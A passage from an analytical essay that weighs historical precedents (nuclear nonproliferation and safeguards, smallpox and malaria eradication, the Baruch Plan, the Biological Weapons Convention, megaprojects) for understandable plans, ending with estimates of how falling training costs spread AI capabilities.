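In the first row, inspectors could meet their goal and still arrive three weeks after the components were finished. The plutonium threshold is also lenient. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms, and the US Department of Energy uses a figure of 4 kilograms in its own planning. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that the agency has not adopted the lower number because inspectors would have to visit about twice as often, and member governments already give the agency too little money. Moore calls the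 difference an arguable "hole" in the system. But the thresholds are public, so any government that dislikes them can argue for changing them.

Measurement errors are a problem mainly at the few plants that process plutonium in bulk, because inspectors at an ordinary power reactor can count the fuel assemblies. Suppose a plant handles 8,000 kilograms a year and the standard error in its annual balance is 1 percent, or 80 kilograms. To keep the false alarm rate to 5 percent, inspectors must ignore any shortfall below about 132 kilograms. They would have a 95 percent chance of detecting a theft only if it reached about 263 kilograms, or 33 significant quantities. The agency therefore draws up balances more often at such plants and now supplements them with continuous monitoring.

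All these methods work best on material that a government has declared. The IAEA's list of possible tricks includes using dummy fuel, falsifying records, and borrowing material from another plant during inspections. Good accounting can expose any of these, but it can't reveal a plant that was left out of the accounts entirely. A modern centrifuge plant for enriching uranium may be no bigger than a supermarket and use little electricity, so satellites can easily miss it.

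Safeguards coverage is also uneven among countries with nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency applies safeguards only to particular items in India, Israel and Pakistan, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The five recognised weapon states voluntarily offer selected facilities for safeguards and may withdraw material from those facilities.

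### How each failure changed the rules

India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that used heavy water from the United States. India called the test a peaceful explosion, and it had not broken the treaty because it had not joined. The suppliers saw that they had been selling the means to make bombs and relying on buyers' promises of peaceful use. From 1975 the main exporters met in London and agreed on common rules for sales of nuclear equipment, with special restraint on plants for enriching uranium or separating plutonium. These exporters became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1992 the group's members stopped most nuclear exports to countries that did not accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. They exempted India in 2008 for strategic and commercial reasons, which made the rule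 seem less principled.

Iraq revealed a bigger weakness, because it ran a secret weapons programme for years while it was a member of the treaty and inspectors were regularly visiting its main nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha. Part of the programme was in other buildings at the same centre. Inspectors discovered it after the Gulf War of 1991, when they had much wider powers. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors photographed lorries carrying away enrichment equipment. The equipment was for the electromagnetic process, which Ernest Lawrence had championed in 1942. Export controls had largely missed it because hardly anyone expected a country to use such an old and inefficient method.

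Iraq exploited a weakness that governments had accepted. West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries wanted to protect commercial secrets and limit the cost of inspections, so the standard agreement negotiated in the early 1970s restricted routine inspections to agreed points in declared plants. The IAEA could also demand special inspections elsewhere, but it had never used that right to look for a hidden site. In 1993 it began a review called Programme 93+2, which led in 1997 to a model *Additional Protocol*. Governments that accept the protocol must report much more, including uranium mining and the manufacture of centrifuge parts, and must let inspectors into more places at short notice. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces for traces of uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to clean away. The IAEA can then draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that it has found no sign of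 undeclared nuclear material or activities anywhere in the country. About 140 countries have a protocol in force, but it is voluntary, and governments with a lot to hide have little reason to accept it.

North Korea showed that catching a violation may not be enough to stop it. The country joined the treaty in 1985 and let inspectors in seven years later, declaring that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all on one occasion. Laboratory analysis of the inspectors' samples showed that it had separated plutonium several times. When the agency demanded access to two suspected waste sites, North Korea gave notice that it would leave the treaty, but suspended the notice one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and new reactors. That deal collapsed in 2002 after American officials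 accused North Korea of enriching uranium in secret. North Korea left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

The inspectors had done their job in this case. But other governments had no response they were willing to use, because a war on the Korean peninsula could have killed hundreds of thousands of people. The Security Council imposed sanctions after the test, but the treaty's members have never agreed on a penalty for leaving. Any member can still leave with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

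Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, found a way around controls aimed at governments and large exporters. In the early 1970s he worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European enrichment company, and took home centrifuge designs and lists of suppliers. He used them to build Pakistan's enrichment plant, then sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through a network of private firms. A factory in Malaysia made centrifuge parts, and intermediaries in Dubai shipped them to buyers. In October 2003 American and British intelligence had a ship carrying such parts to Libya diverted to an Italian port. Libya gave up its programme two months later and handed over documents that included a bomb design. The Security Council responded in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which obliges every country, whether or not it has joined the NPT, to outlaw such trade and control its exports.

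Not all of Khan's customers succeeded. Libya bought thousands of parts but never got a working enrichment plant. But the network had sold much of the expertise that was supposed to be scarce, and governments did not learn the full extent of its sales until more than fifteen years after the first one.

### Kennedy's warning and the nine armed states

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy told reporters that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations may have these weapons". Today nine countries have them, the five recognised as nuclear-weapon states by the Non-Proliferation Treaty plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the weapons left on their soil when the Soviet Union broke up.

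Nuclear weapons have spread more slowly since the nonproliferation treaty was signed in 1968. Six countries built a bomb between 1945 and the signing, or about one every four years, counting Israel, which most historians think had one by 1967. Only India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have built one in the 58 years since, or about one every fourteen and a half years. North Korea is the only country to have joined the treaty and then built a bomb.

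Far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than Kennedy feared, but the gap between 25 and nine overstates the achievement. He was warning about what might happen if nothing changed, and 25 was closer to the number of countries able to build a bomb than to a forecast of how many would, since many didn't want one. The comparison also leaves out disarmament, the other half of the bargain. The number of warheads worldwide fell from roughly 70,000 in the mid-1980s to an estimated 12,187 in January 2026, mostly because of agreements between Washington and Moscow and the end of the Cold War. The reductions are now ending. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimated in *World nuclear forces* that about 9,745 of the remaining warheads were in military stockpiles for potential use, roughly 130 more than a year earlier.

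### Why there are so few

Roughly thirty countries have explored building nuclear weapons. Those that began and then stopped are the best evidence about what limited the number of nuclear-armed countries.

| Country | When it stopped | Relation to the treaty | Most likely reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Late 1960s | Signed in 1968, as it was giving up | Cost, doubts about military value |
| South Korea | Mid-1970s | Ratified in 1975, with its programme under way | American threats to the alliance |
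| Taiwan | 1970s, and again in 1988 | Member throughout | American pressure, helped by inspections |
| Argentina and Brazil | Around 1990 | Joined in 1995 and 1998 | End of military rule and of their rivalry |
| South Africa | 1989–91 | Joined in 1991, after dismantling its bombs | End of the Cold War and of apartheid |
| Libya | 2003 | Member since 1975 | Sanctions, Western pressure, slow progress |

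The treaty does not look like the main reason any of these countries gave up its nuclear weapons programme. Taiwan and Libya broke their promises while they were members, and Argentina, Brazil and South Africa stopped before they joined. A sceptic could conclude that countries sign when they have already decided not to build a bomb, and that the treaty does little more than record that decision.

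That goes too far, because the table leaves out countries that never began. In 2016, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for the sceptic's objection by estimating how likely each country was to ratify the treaty. They still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is helpful evidence, but such methods can adjust only for differences that researchers can measure, and they can't measure a government's private intentions.

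American alliances explain much of the nuclear restraint among rich countries. West Germany, Japan and South Korea all had a frightening neighbour and the industry to build a bomb, and the United States had promised to defend all three. But Britain and France also had American protection, and they built their own bombs. South Korea began its weapons programme when it came to doubt that American troops would stay, which supports the explanation and shows how fragile this kind of restraint is.

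American pressure could work where an alliance alone did not, because an ally had something to lose. In 1975 and 1976 American officials warned South Korea that buying a French plant for separating plutonium would put the whole relationship at risk, and South Korea cancelled the order. Nicholas Miller, another political scientist, argued in 2014 that the threat of American sanctions works mostly by deterring governments that depend on the United States from ever starting a weapons program. On his account, the countries that actually suffer sanctions, such as Pakistan and North Korea, are therefore the ones least likely to give in. His argument is hard to test, because a government deterred in secret looks much like one that never wanted a bomb.

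Cost and lack of interest account for many of the remaining cases. A small arsenal is expensive to build, may provoke a neighbour into building one too, and is no use in most disputes. Cost alone is a weak explanation, however, because North Korea and Pakistan built arsenals while Switzerland and Canada, which are much richer, did not.

The treaty probably matters most because it strengthens the other causes of restraint. When American officials put pressure on Taiwan, they could cite its promise and the inspectors' evidence. A government that was unsure whether to build a bomb could wait if it had some assurance that its neighbours were waiting too. But nobody can say how many of the nuclear powers Kennedy warned about would have emerged without the treaty. SIPRI now reports worsening relations between the United States and its allies, along with debates in Europe and East Asia about a larger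 role for nuclear weapons. If those allies stay non-nuclear without confidence in American protection, the case that the treaty itself prevents proliferation will look stronger.

### The regime in December 2026

Iran is the hardest current case. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and on the same day Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning, and the United States later joined in. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

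The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, and ended the inspectors' count of Iran's uranium. According to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026), the last estimate of Iran's highly enriched uranium was 440.9 kilograms on the day the bombing began, and the agency cannot establish how much there is now or where it is. The uranium was enriched to as much as 60 percent. If all of it was at that level, it contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities, and 98 percent of the enrichment work was done.

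The agency aims to detect the loss of a single significant quantity of such material within a month, but by November 2026 it had been unable to check for seventeen months. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed* that inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr in the previous quarter. A second war began on 28 February 2026 and brought more strikes on nuclear sites, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Yudkowsky and Soares's website cites the June 2025 strike as a case where backing a treaty with force worked. Bombing did set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but it also caused inspectors to lose track of the uranium that mattered most.

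Iran might also leave the treaty, as North Korea did. Ebrahim Azizi, chair of the Iranian parliament's national security committee, said in November that parliament would quickly pass a withdrawal law once the country's leaders decided to leave, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026).

The dispute over Iran also helped prevent agreement at the treaty's latest review conference. Members hold these conferences about every five years. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its safeguarded sites. On 22 May the conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the text forward because he saw no consensus. This was the third review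 conference in a row to end without agreement, after the United States objected in 2015 and Russia objected in 2022.

Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". That may be too strong, because the members' obligations do not depend on an agreed statement and delegates of all kinds still expressed support for the treaty. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, draws the narrower lesson that these conferences should not focus on regional disputes. But the conferences are the only occasion on which all the members review how the bargain is going, and the members have not agreed on an assessment since 2010.

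New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads until it expired on 5 February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. When the six months were up, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that Moscow had offered to keep the old limits, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. China has about 620 warheads and is adding to them faster than any other country.

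On 19 November the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement contained no steps towards limits on arsenals, but that President Xi Jinping did not repeat China's usual condition that the other two make deep cuts before it will negotiate. That is a small opening for negotiation, but for now the five recognised powers are further from keeping their side of the 1968 bargain than they were a decade ago.

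### Whose plan was it?

A few overseers did consider something like a whole strategy. After China's first test in October 1964, President Lyndon Johnson asked a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defense, whether the United States should try to stop the spread of nuclear weapons at all. Some officials thought it might be better to let friendly countries such as India or Japan have them. In January 1965 the committee told Johnson that stopping the spread was clearly in the national interest. It recommended negotiating a treaty, strengthening inspections, and pressuring or reassuring particular countries. Johnson could read and question this plan, and he took up much of it over the next three years.

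But Johnson had authority over only one government. The regime's other overseers included more than a hundred parliaments, the Security Council, the IAEA's board and the exporters in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and each approved some part of it. Countries could sign the same treaty without agreeing on its purpose. The United States and the Soviet Union mainly wanted to keep others from getting the bomb, while many non-nuclear countries wanted access to reactors and an end to the arms race.

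Those who signed the treaty could see its main weaknesses: members could leave, disarmament had no deadline, and inspections were limited as a deliberate compromise. Nobody in 1968 laid out the export controls, environmental sampling and laws against private smuggling that came later, because each was a response to something that a particular country or Khan had done. Unlike smallpox, Iraq changed its behaviour to evade the people searching, hiding its programme with the inspectors' routine in mind.

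The overseers also had no easy way to correct the treaty. An amendment needs a majority of all members, including all five recognised weapon states and every member on the IAEA's board, and it binds only the countries that ratify it. Governments have never amended the NPT, although they have adjusted the Montreal Protocol many times in ways that bind all its members. They have had to develop the nonproliferation regime through voluntary protocols, exporters' clubs and Security Council resolutions, which are easier to start but leave gaps wherever a government declines to take part. The overseers generally understood each measure as they adopted it, but no one ever had a plan for the whole regime to approve or reject.

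## Were these cases chosen because they succeeded?

To a large extent, they were. Anyone looking for world-changing plans that officials could understand will soon think of the Manhattan Project and smallpox eradication, which are famous because they worked. A list made this way leaves out clear plans that failed and enormous changes that nobody planned.

One sound example is enough for the argument from history, so it doesn't matter how we found it. But to show that plans usually work when overseers can understand them, or that being understandable improves a plan's chances, we have to count the failures too.

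Suppose that 100 projects tried to change the world, and that the ten that succeeded all had legible plans. If ten of the 90 failures also had legible plans, then half of the projects with legible plans succeeded. If all 90 did, only one in ten succeeded, and legibility does not distinguish successes from failures. We can't tell which is true by studying only the ten successes, because they would be the same in both cases.

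Disease eradication is one of the few fields where we can roughly count both successes and failures. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* (Cohen, 2019) mentions earlier campaigns against hookworm, malaria, yellow fever and yaws, all of which failed. Smallpox is still the only human disease anyone has eradicated. Five campaigns are a tiny sample, and some were only regional, but one success in five is a more sobering record than four out of four. Candau, the WHO director-general, doubted that smallpox eradication was possible, and reportedly told Henderson that he wanted an American in charge so that the United States would get the blame when it failed.

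### Malaria, 1955–69

The malaria campaign is the best comparison for smallpox because the World Health Assembly approved both. In 1955 it voted by an overwhelming majority to eradicate malaria, mainly by spraying the inside walls of houses with the insecticide DDT. Mosquitoes rest on walls after biting, and one or two sprayings of DDT a year would kill them, whereas older insecticides had needed weekly spraying.

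The plan had a clear mechanism, which the epidemiologist George Macdonald put into mathematical form in the 1950s. A mosquito must bite an infected person, live long enough for the parasite to mature inside it, and then bite someone else. In Macdonald's model, the number of people whom one case infects is proportional to

m a² pⁿ / (−ln p)

Here m is the number of mosquitoes per person, a is the number of times a mosquito bites people per day, p is its chance of surviving a day, and n is the number of days the parasite takes to mature, often about ten. Halving the number of mosquitoes halves transmission. Reducing daily survival from 90 to 80 percent cuts transmission by a factor of almost seven, because few mosquitoes then live long enough to pass the parasite on. This was a strong argument for killing adult mosquitoes instead of draining marshes, and a delegate could have checked it with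 a table of logarithms.

A regional director of UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, told its board in 1955 that a malaria eradication campaign would last four or five years, followed by three years of consolidation. *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)* (Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso, 2011) reports that the planners assumed they already knew all they needed to and that further research was unnecessary. They forbade local departures from the central plan and dropped older measures such as draining marshes. They also preferred to hire young staff whom WHO had trained in the new method, because experienced malaria scientists tended to modify it.

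Mosquitoes in Greece had begun to resist DDT in 1951. Supporters of the campaign cited this as a reason to hurry, before the insecticide stopped working elsewhere. In southern Mexico, mosquitoes avoided the sprayed walls, so spraying did much less to shorten their lives. Researchers confirmed in 1960 that the parasite had become resistant to chloroquine, the main drug. American contributions, which made up more than 85 percent of WHO's special malaria fund, stopped in 1963.

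Besides money and resistance, another problem was finding the last cases once spraying had nearly ended transmission in an area. Many countries had no rural health service to do it. WHO's expert committee first advised managers to intensify the search when cases fell to "manageable proportions". Managers wanted something more precise, so the committee gave them numbers, such as fewer than 0.5 cases a year per 1,000 people. The committee meant these as guides, to be weighed against what local services could do, but managers treated them as thresholds for moving to the next phase. In Sri Lanka, which had been a model for training malaria staff, the surveillance system did not react to four years of worsening figures, and a major epidemic followed in 1968 and 1969. In 1969 the Assembly accepted that some countries could not eradicate malaria soon and should settle for controlling it.

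*The Global Health System* credits the campaign with considerable success in 25 countries, mostly islands and fairly rich places. But the campaign never covered much of sub-Saharan Africa, where malaria was worst.

| | Smallpox campaign from 1967 | Malaria campaign, 1955–69 |
|---|---|---|
| Main tool | One dose of vaccine, effective for years | Insecticide, once or twice a year |
| Finding cases | Distinctive rash, very few silent infections | Many infections without symptoms |
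| Resistance | None to the vaccine | Mosquitoes to DDT, parasites to chloroquine |
| Local changes to the method | Encouraged | Forbidden |
| Organisation | Worked through ordinary health services | Largely separate from them |
| Research during the campaign | Continuous | Neglected until problems spread |

The first three rows describe the diseases and the tools, and the last three describe management. Nájera and colleagues emphasise management, and China's experience supports their view. China eliminated malaria from most of its territory by patiently finding cases locally, partly in defiance of WHO's instructions. But better management would probably not have been enough everywhere. Cohen notes that one malaria case can lead to far more infections than one smallpox case. If one case in a badly affected area would infect 100 people, a sevenfold cut would still leave about 15 infections.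 Henderson, who ran the smallpox campaign, did not think malaria campaigns could repeat its success with the tools available.

The Assembly could answer three of the five questions about this plan: what the goal was, why it should work and what the steps were. On the fourth, about harm, critics had warned that people who lost their immunity would be in danger if spraying stopped. They also pointed out in 1955 that nobody knew how to deal with tropical Africa. The Assembly had the weakest answer to the fifth question, which was what would show that the plan was failing. The malaria campaign is therefore only partly a case of a fully understood plan that failed, and it shows how easily overseers can mistake a clear mechanism for a complete plan.

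This failure was partly why the smallpox planners of 1966 left each country to work out the details.

### The Baruch Plan

The malaria campaign ran for fourteen years before its overseers gave up on the timetable, but the Baruch Plan never started. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace the plan to the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which a group including Oppenheimer prepared for the State Department in March 1946. The group thought inspections alone could not stop countries from building bombs. They proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous nuclear activity, while countries kept their power stations and peaceful research. The authority would spread its plants around the world so that no country would gain too much if the arrangement collapsed.

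Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman appointed to present the plan at the United Nations, made it harsher. He left mining and refining to private companies and demanded swift punishment for violators, which no country could escape by using its Security Council veto. He also wanted a survey of Soviet uranium resources as a first step, while the United States would give up its bombs only at the end.

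Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Every country would destroy its atomic weapons within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each government would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. Since only the United States had any bombs, it would have disarmed before anyone knew whether the controls worked.

Henry Wallace, by then Secretary of Commerce, compared the problem to a card game. He said the Soviet Union had two cards, American ignorance of its uranium supplies and of its scientific progress, and Baruch was asking it to show both before the United States decided whether to keep playing. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan failed without Soviet support.

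Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. Stalin was already committed to building a bomb and did not want foreign inspectors in the Soviet Union. American generals wanted to keep their bombs because they could not otherwise stop a Soviet invasion of Europe. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have shown it where to bomb the Soviet Union. They conclude that clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have saved the plan.

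The participants didn't understand everything. The Acheson-Lilienthal group believed that engineers could "denature" uranium to make it unusable in a bomb, which is impossible. Baruch spent months fighting over the veto, although critics pointed out that it would hardly matter, since a great power caught cheating would face the threat of war whatever the voting rules were. But each side understood the main issue, which was who would be exposed first. The Soviet government had good reason to reject the plan because it understood what it would lose in the first step.

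Nobody tried the plan, so its failure is no evidence about whether international ownership would have worked. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that the episode is in some ways a single observation, and that one large shock might have changed the outcome. The Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded two decades later, but its first step was much easier for the great powers because they could keep their weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable to each other's weapons and wanted to stop other countries from getting them.

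### A ban without inspectors

The Soviet Union did agree to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, and then broke it on a huge scale. The convention's rule was very simple, that no country may develop, make or keep biological weapons. Britain's original draft also banned research and provided for inspections, but Leitenberg (2014) recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions. At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own programme.

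That programme eventually had 40 to 50 facilities, some of which could have started making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of being ordered to. Western governments got decisive evidence only in October 1989, when the director of one of the main laboratories defected to Britain. President Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme and repeatedly denied it. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted it in 1992, twenty years after the signing.

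Military historians find that simple bans last better than complicated ones. AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* excerpts the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who argues that "no gas" is an easier rule to keep than "some gas" and counts the ban on biological weapons among the more successful ones. That is generous, given the size of the Soviet programme. His other explanation, that fear of retaliation in kind restrains countries more than a treaty does, fits the case better, because the United States had just destroyed its own biological weapons and could no longer retaliate with them.

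Inspections might not have been enough either, since Iraq hid a nuclear programme despite them. But without them the other members had no regular way to find out about violations. Governments are still arguing about how to check compliance. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reported in September that their working group had five negotiating days left to finish its proposals for a review conference in 2027.

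### Changes that nobody planned

The list of successes also omits changes like the spread of the internet, which affected daily life more than any of the four projects and had no overall plan. In 1969 the American defence research agency linked computers at four research centres, mainly so that scientists could share expensive machines. Email was an afterthought, but within a few years it made up most of the traffic. In 1989 Tim Berners-Lee proposed a system of linked documents to help CERN, the European physics laboratory, keep track of its information. His manager wrote "vague but exciting" on the proposal. CERN gave the software away in 1993, and by 1995 the American government had handed the main network to private companies.

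Each of these steps had a budget and a purpose, and somebody could have refused it. No one approved, or could have approved, the combined result, which includes online banking, social media and new kinds of crime. The officials of 1969 could not have given a useful answer if asked what harm their network might do.

This means we can't infer good planning from the size of an effect, though it doesn't weaken the argument from history. The internet is also little help to anyone who wants to end a particular danger, since governments cannot order an unplanned change and expect it to do what they want.

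### What the study of large projects adds

Bent Flyvbjerg's database of projects costing a billion dollars or more is better evidence than a list of famous cases because it includes the failures. In *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why*, Flyvbjerg (2014) found that nine out of ten such projects go over budget. Rail projects cost 45 percent more than planned on average and attract about half the expected passengers. The owners of the Channel Tunnel told investors to allow 10 percent for surprises in construction, but the tunnel cost 80 percent more than planned.

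By this standard the Manhattan Project and smallpox eradication were also badly planned, since both cost far more than estimated. Cost overruns therefore do not distinguish the successes from the failures. A project can go far over budget and still succeed if its benefits are large enough and its funders keep paying.

More troubling for overseers, Flyvbjerg finds that governments tend to choose the projects with the most misleading estimates, which he calls "survival of the unfittest". Suppose two tunnels would each cost $2 billion, but their promoters estimate $1.9 billion and $1.1 billion. Although both plans are easy to read, a government that compares them will choose the second tunnel. Only a reviewer who checks the estimates against what similar tunnels have cost can protect the government, and planners tend to resist this comparison because they think their project is unique.

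Flyvbjerg also rejects the "Hiding Hand", the economist Albert Hirschman's idea that it can be lucky when planners underestimate difficulties, because otherwise they would never start. Smallpox eradication looks like a good example, since Henderson said it proved "infinitely more difficult than I or anyone else had imagined". But malaria eradication also proved harder than its planners had imagined, and their ignorance did not help.

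The political scientist James Scott made a different argument against clear plans in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). He argued that governments make society "legible" by simplifying it until officials can count and control it, and that they often destroy what made it work. German foresters replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single kind of tree, which were easy to measure. The first generation grew well, but later ones did badly because the soil and wildlife had suffered. In the 1970s Tanzania moved millions of farmers into planned villages, often by force and onto worse land, and harvests fell.

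Scott was writing about making people and forests legible to officials, which is different from making a plan legible to its overseers. But the second can lead to the first, because the quickest way to write a one-page plan is to assume that every village is alike. The malaria planners did much the same when they sent one method everywhere. The smallpox campaign mostly avoided this, and William Foege described it as 20 programmes trying different things. The campaign did sometimes use force, however. Cohen quotes an epidemiologist's account of vaccination in Bangladesh: "When they locked their doors, we broke down their doors and vaccinated them."

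Scott chose schemes that had failed, so his evidence has the opposite selection problem and can't show that simplification usually ends in disaster. He didn't think it does, and blamed the worst cases on simplification combined with overconfidence, an authoritarian government and a public too weak to resist.

### What separated the successes from the failures

One difference was whether the tool worked everywhere the plan needed it. Smallpox vaccine did, once its quality improved, and so did the substitutes for CFCs, but DDT did not. A clearer plan could not have made up for that, though a pilot project in tropical Africa might have revealed the problem before the World Health Assembly promised to eradicate malaria.

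The cases also differed in whose consent the plan required and what those parties had to give up first. The Manhattan Project needed approval from only one government, which funded it throughout. The Montreal Protocol needed almost every country's consent, and its negotiators made joining cheaper than staying out. Baruch needed Stalin's consent but asked him to take the first risk. The Soviet Union readily agreed to the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because the treaty gave it no practical reason to comply.

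The successful projects also had ways to discover mistakes and the authority to act on them. Los Alamos measured its plutonium and changed the bomb's design, and smallpox teams counted cases and changed which method they prioritized. Malaria managers also had figures, but they were under orders not to depart from the plan. Legibility probably helps most in discovering mistakes, because overseers can't tell that a plan is going wrong unless they know what it was supposed to achieve and by when.

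Luck mattered as well. Henderson thought that the smallpox campaign might have failed if it had begun a year earlier or later, and that several national programmes "hung by a thread".

These explanations are somewhat suspect, because differences between a handful of cases are easy to find once we know how each one ended. The evidence that a working tool mattered is the strongest, since the same Assembly approved the malaria and smallpox campaigns and the diseases differed in ways anyone can check. The evidence that consent mattered is weaker, because the Baruch Plan failed for so many reasons.

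## What do falling costs and fast diffusion do to the precedents?

The Montreal negotiators had to change the plans of only a few chemical companies, and only five countries had tested a nuclear weapon when governments began signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. AI looks similar at the moment because only a handful of companies can train the most capable models. But a plan that restrains a few capable actors fails once many others can afford the same capability. *Diffusion*, the spread of a capability from its first few holders to many others, has been much faster in AI than it was for nuclear weapons, so a plan for AI could fail this way even if its overseers fully understood it when they approved it.

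### Three ways for a capability to spread

Developers train an AI model by adjusting billions of numbers, called its parameters or weights, until it does well on a huge body of examples. The *training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Reaching a given level of ability gets cheaper because better algorithms and data reduce the number of operations, and because better chips perform more operations per dollar. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, combine the two in one expression:

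performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

Here f_h converts dollars into operations, f_a converts operations into performance, and both improve over time. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

A capability can also spread without any new training, because a finished model is a file. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would fit on a portable drive. The developers of *open-weight models* publish that file, which contains the model's weights, for anyone to download and run, and a thief might copy one that its developer meant to keep. The atomic spies gave the Soviet Union a bomb design, but Soviet engineers still had to build the reactors and factories. Someone who steals a model's weights skips the training and needs only enough chips to run the model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?*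 (2026) describes weights as "globally copyable, and hard to recall".

### How fast training gets cheaper

Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, published the fullest recent survey of software progress, *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). The survey's best guess is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold.

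The range is so wide because developers often keep their training compute secret, and models reach top scores on most tests before anyone can follow a long trend. Researchers who plot the model that reached each level of ability with the least training compute therefore fit lines to only a handful of points. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* used this method and reached the figure in its title by weighting the lines subjectively. A simpler comparison gives a much lower figure. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but does far better on a standard test of knowledge, which Epoch AI calculates implies a two- to fivefold gain per year.

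It is also unclear what these numbers measure. Much of the gain may come from better training data, some of which larger models wrote. Much of the rest may depend on scale. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), newer methods help far more in large training runs than in small ones. For training runs of only 10¹⁶ operations, software might have become just 20 times more efficient over a decade, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000 times. Most of the measured gain came from one change, the switch to the transformer design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. If progress does depend on scale, a plan that stopped developers from doing ever larger training runs would also slow improvements in software.

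Chips improve more slowly, and the data on them are better. Epoch AI found that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49 percent more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. Performance per dollar hardly improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's next generation. These figures use the chips' advertised peak speeds, which real training runs do not reach.

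Let a be the factor by which software reduces the necessary operations each year, and h the factor by which chips give more operations per dollar. The cost of a training run after t years is then

cost(t) = cost(0) / (a × h)ᵗ

With a = 3 and h = 1.4, a $100 million run costs $100 million divided by 4.2³, or about $1.35 million, after three years. With Epoch AI's current figures of 10 and 1.49, it costs about $30,000. The same formula also gives the time until a run that now costs C comes within reach of someone with a budget of B:

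t = ln(C / B) / ln(a × h)

The last column of the table applies this to a $1 billion run and a budget of $1 million, an amount a small company could afford.

| Software gain per year (a) | Chip gain per year (h) | Cost of a $100 million run after three years | Years until a $1 billion run costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no progress) | 1.49 | $30 million | 17 |
| 2 | 1.49 | $3.8 million | 6.3 |
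| 3 | 1.4 | $1.35 million | 4.8 |
| 10 | 1.49 | $30,000 | 2.6 |
| 50 | 1.49 | $240 | 1.6 |

The bottom row is not a believable forecast, and even the row above it may be too fast to hold for long. Epoch AI points out that tenfold progress every year would make DeepSeek-V3 a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier and has a fairly similar design. If only chips kept improving, as in the top row, the billion-dollar run would stay out of reach for 17 years, so how long a restraint could work depends heavily on whether it also covers research on algorithms.

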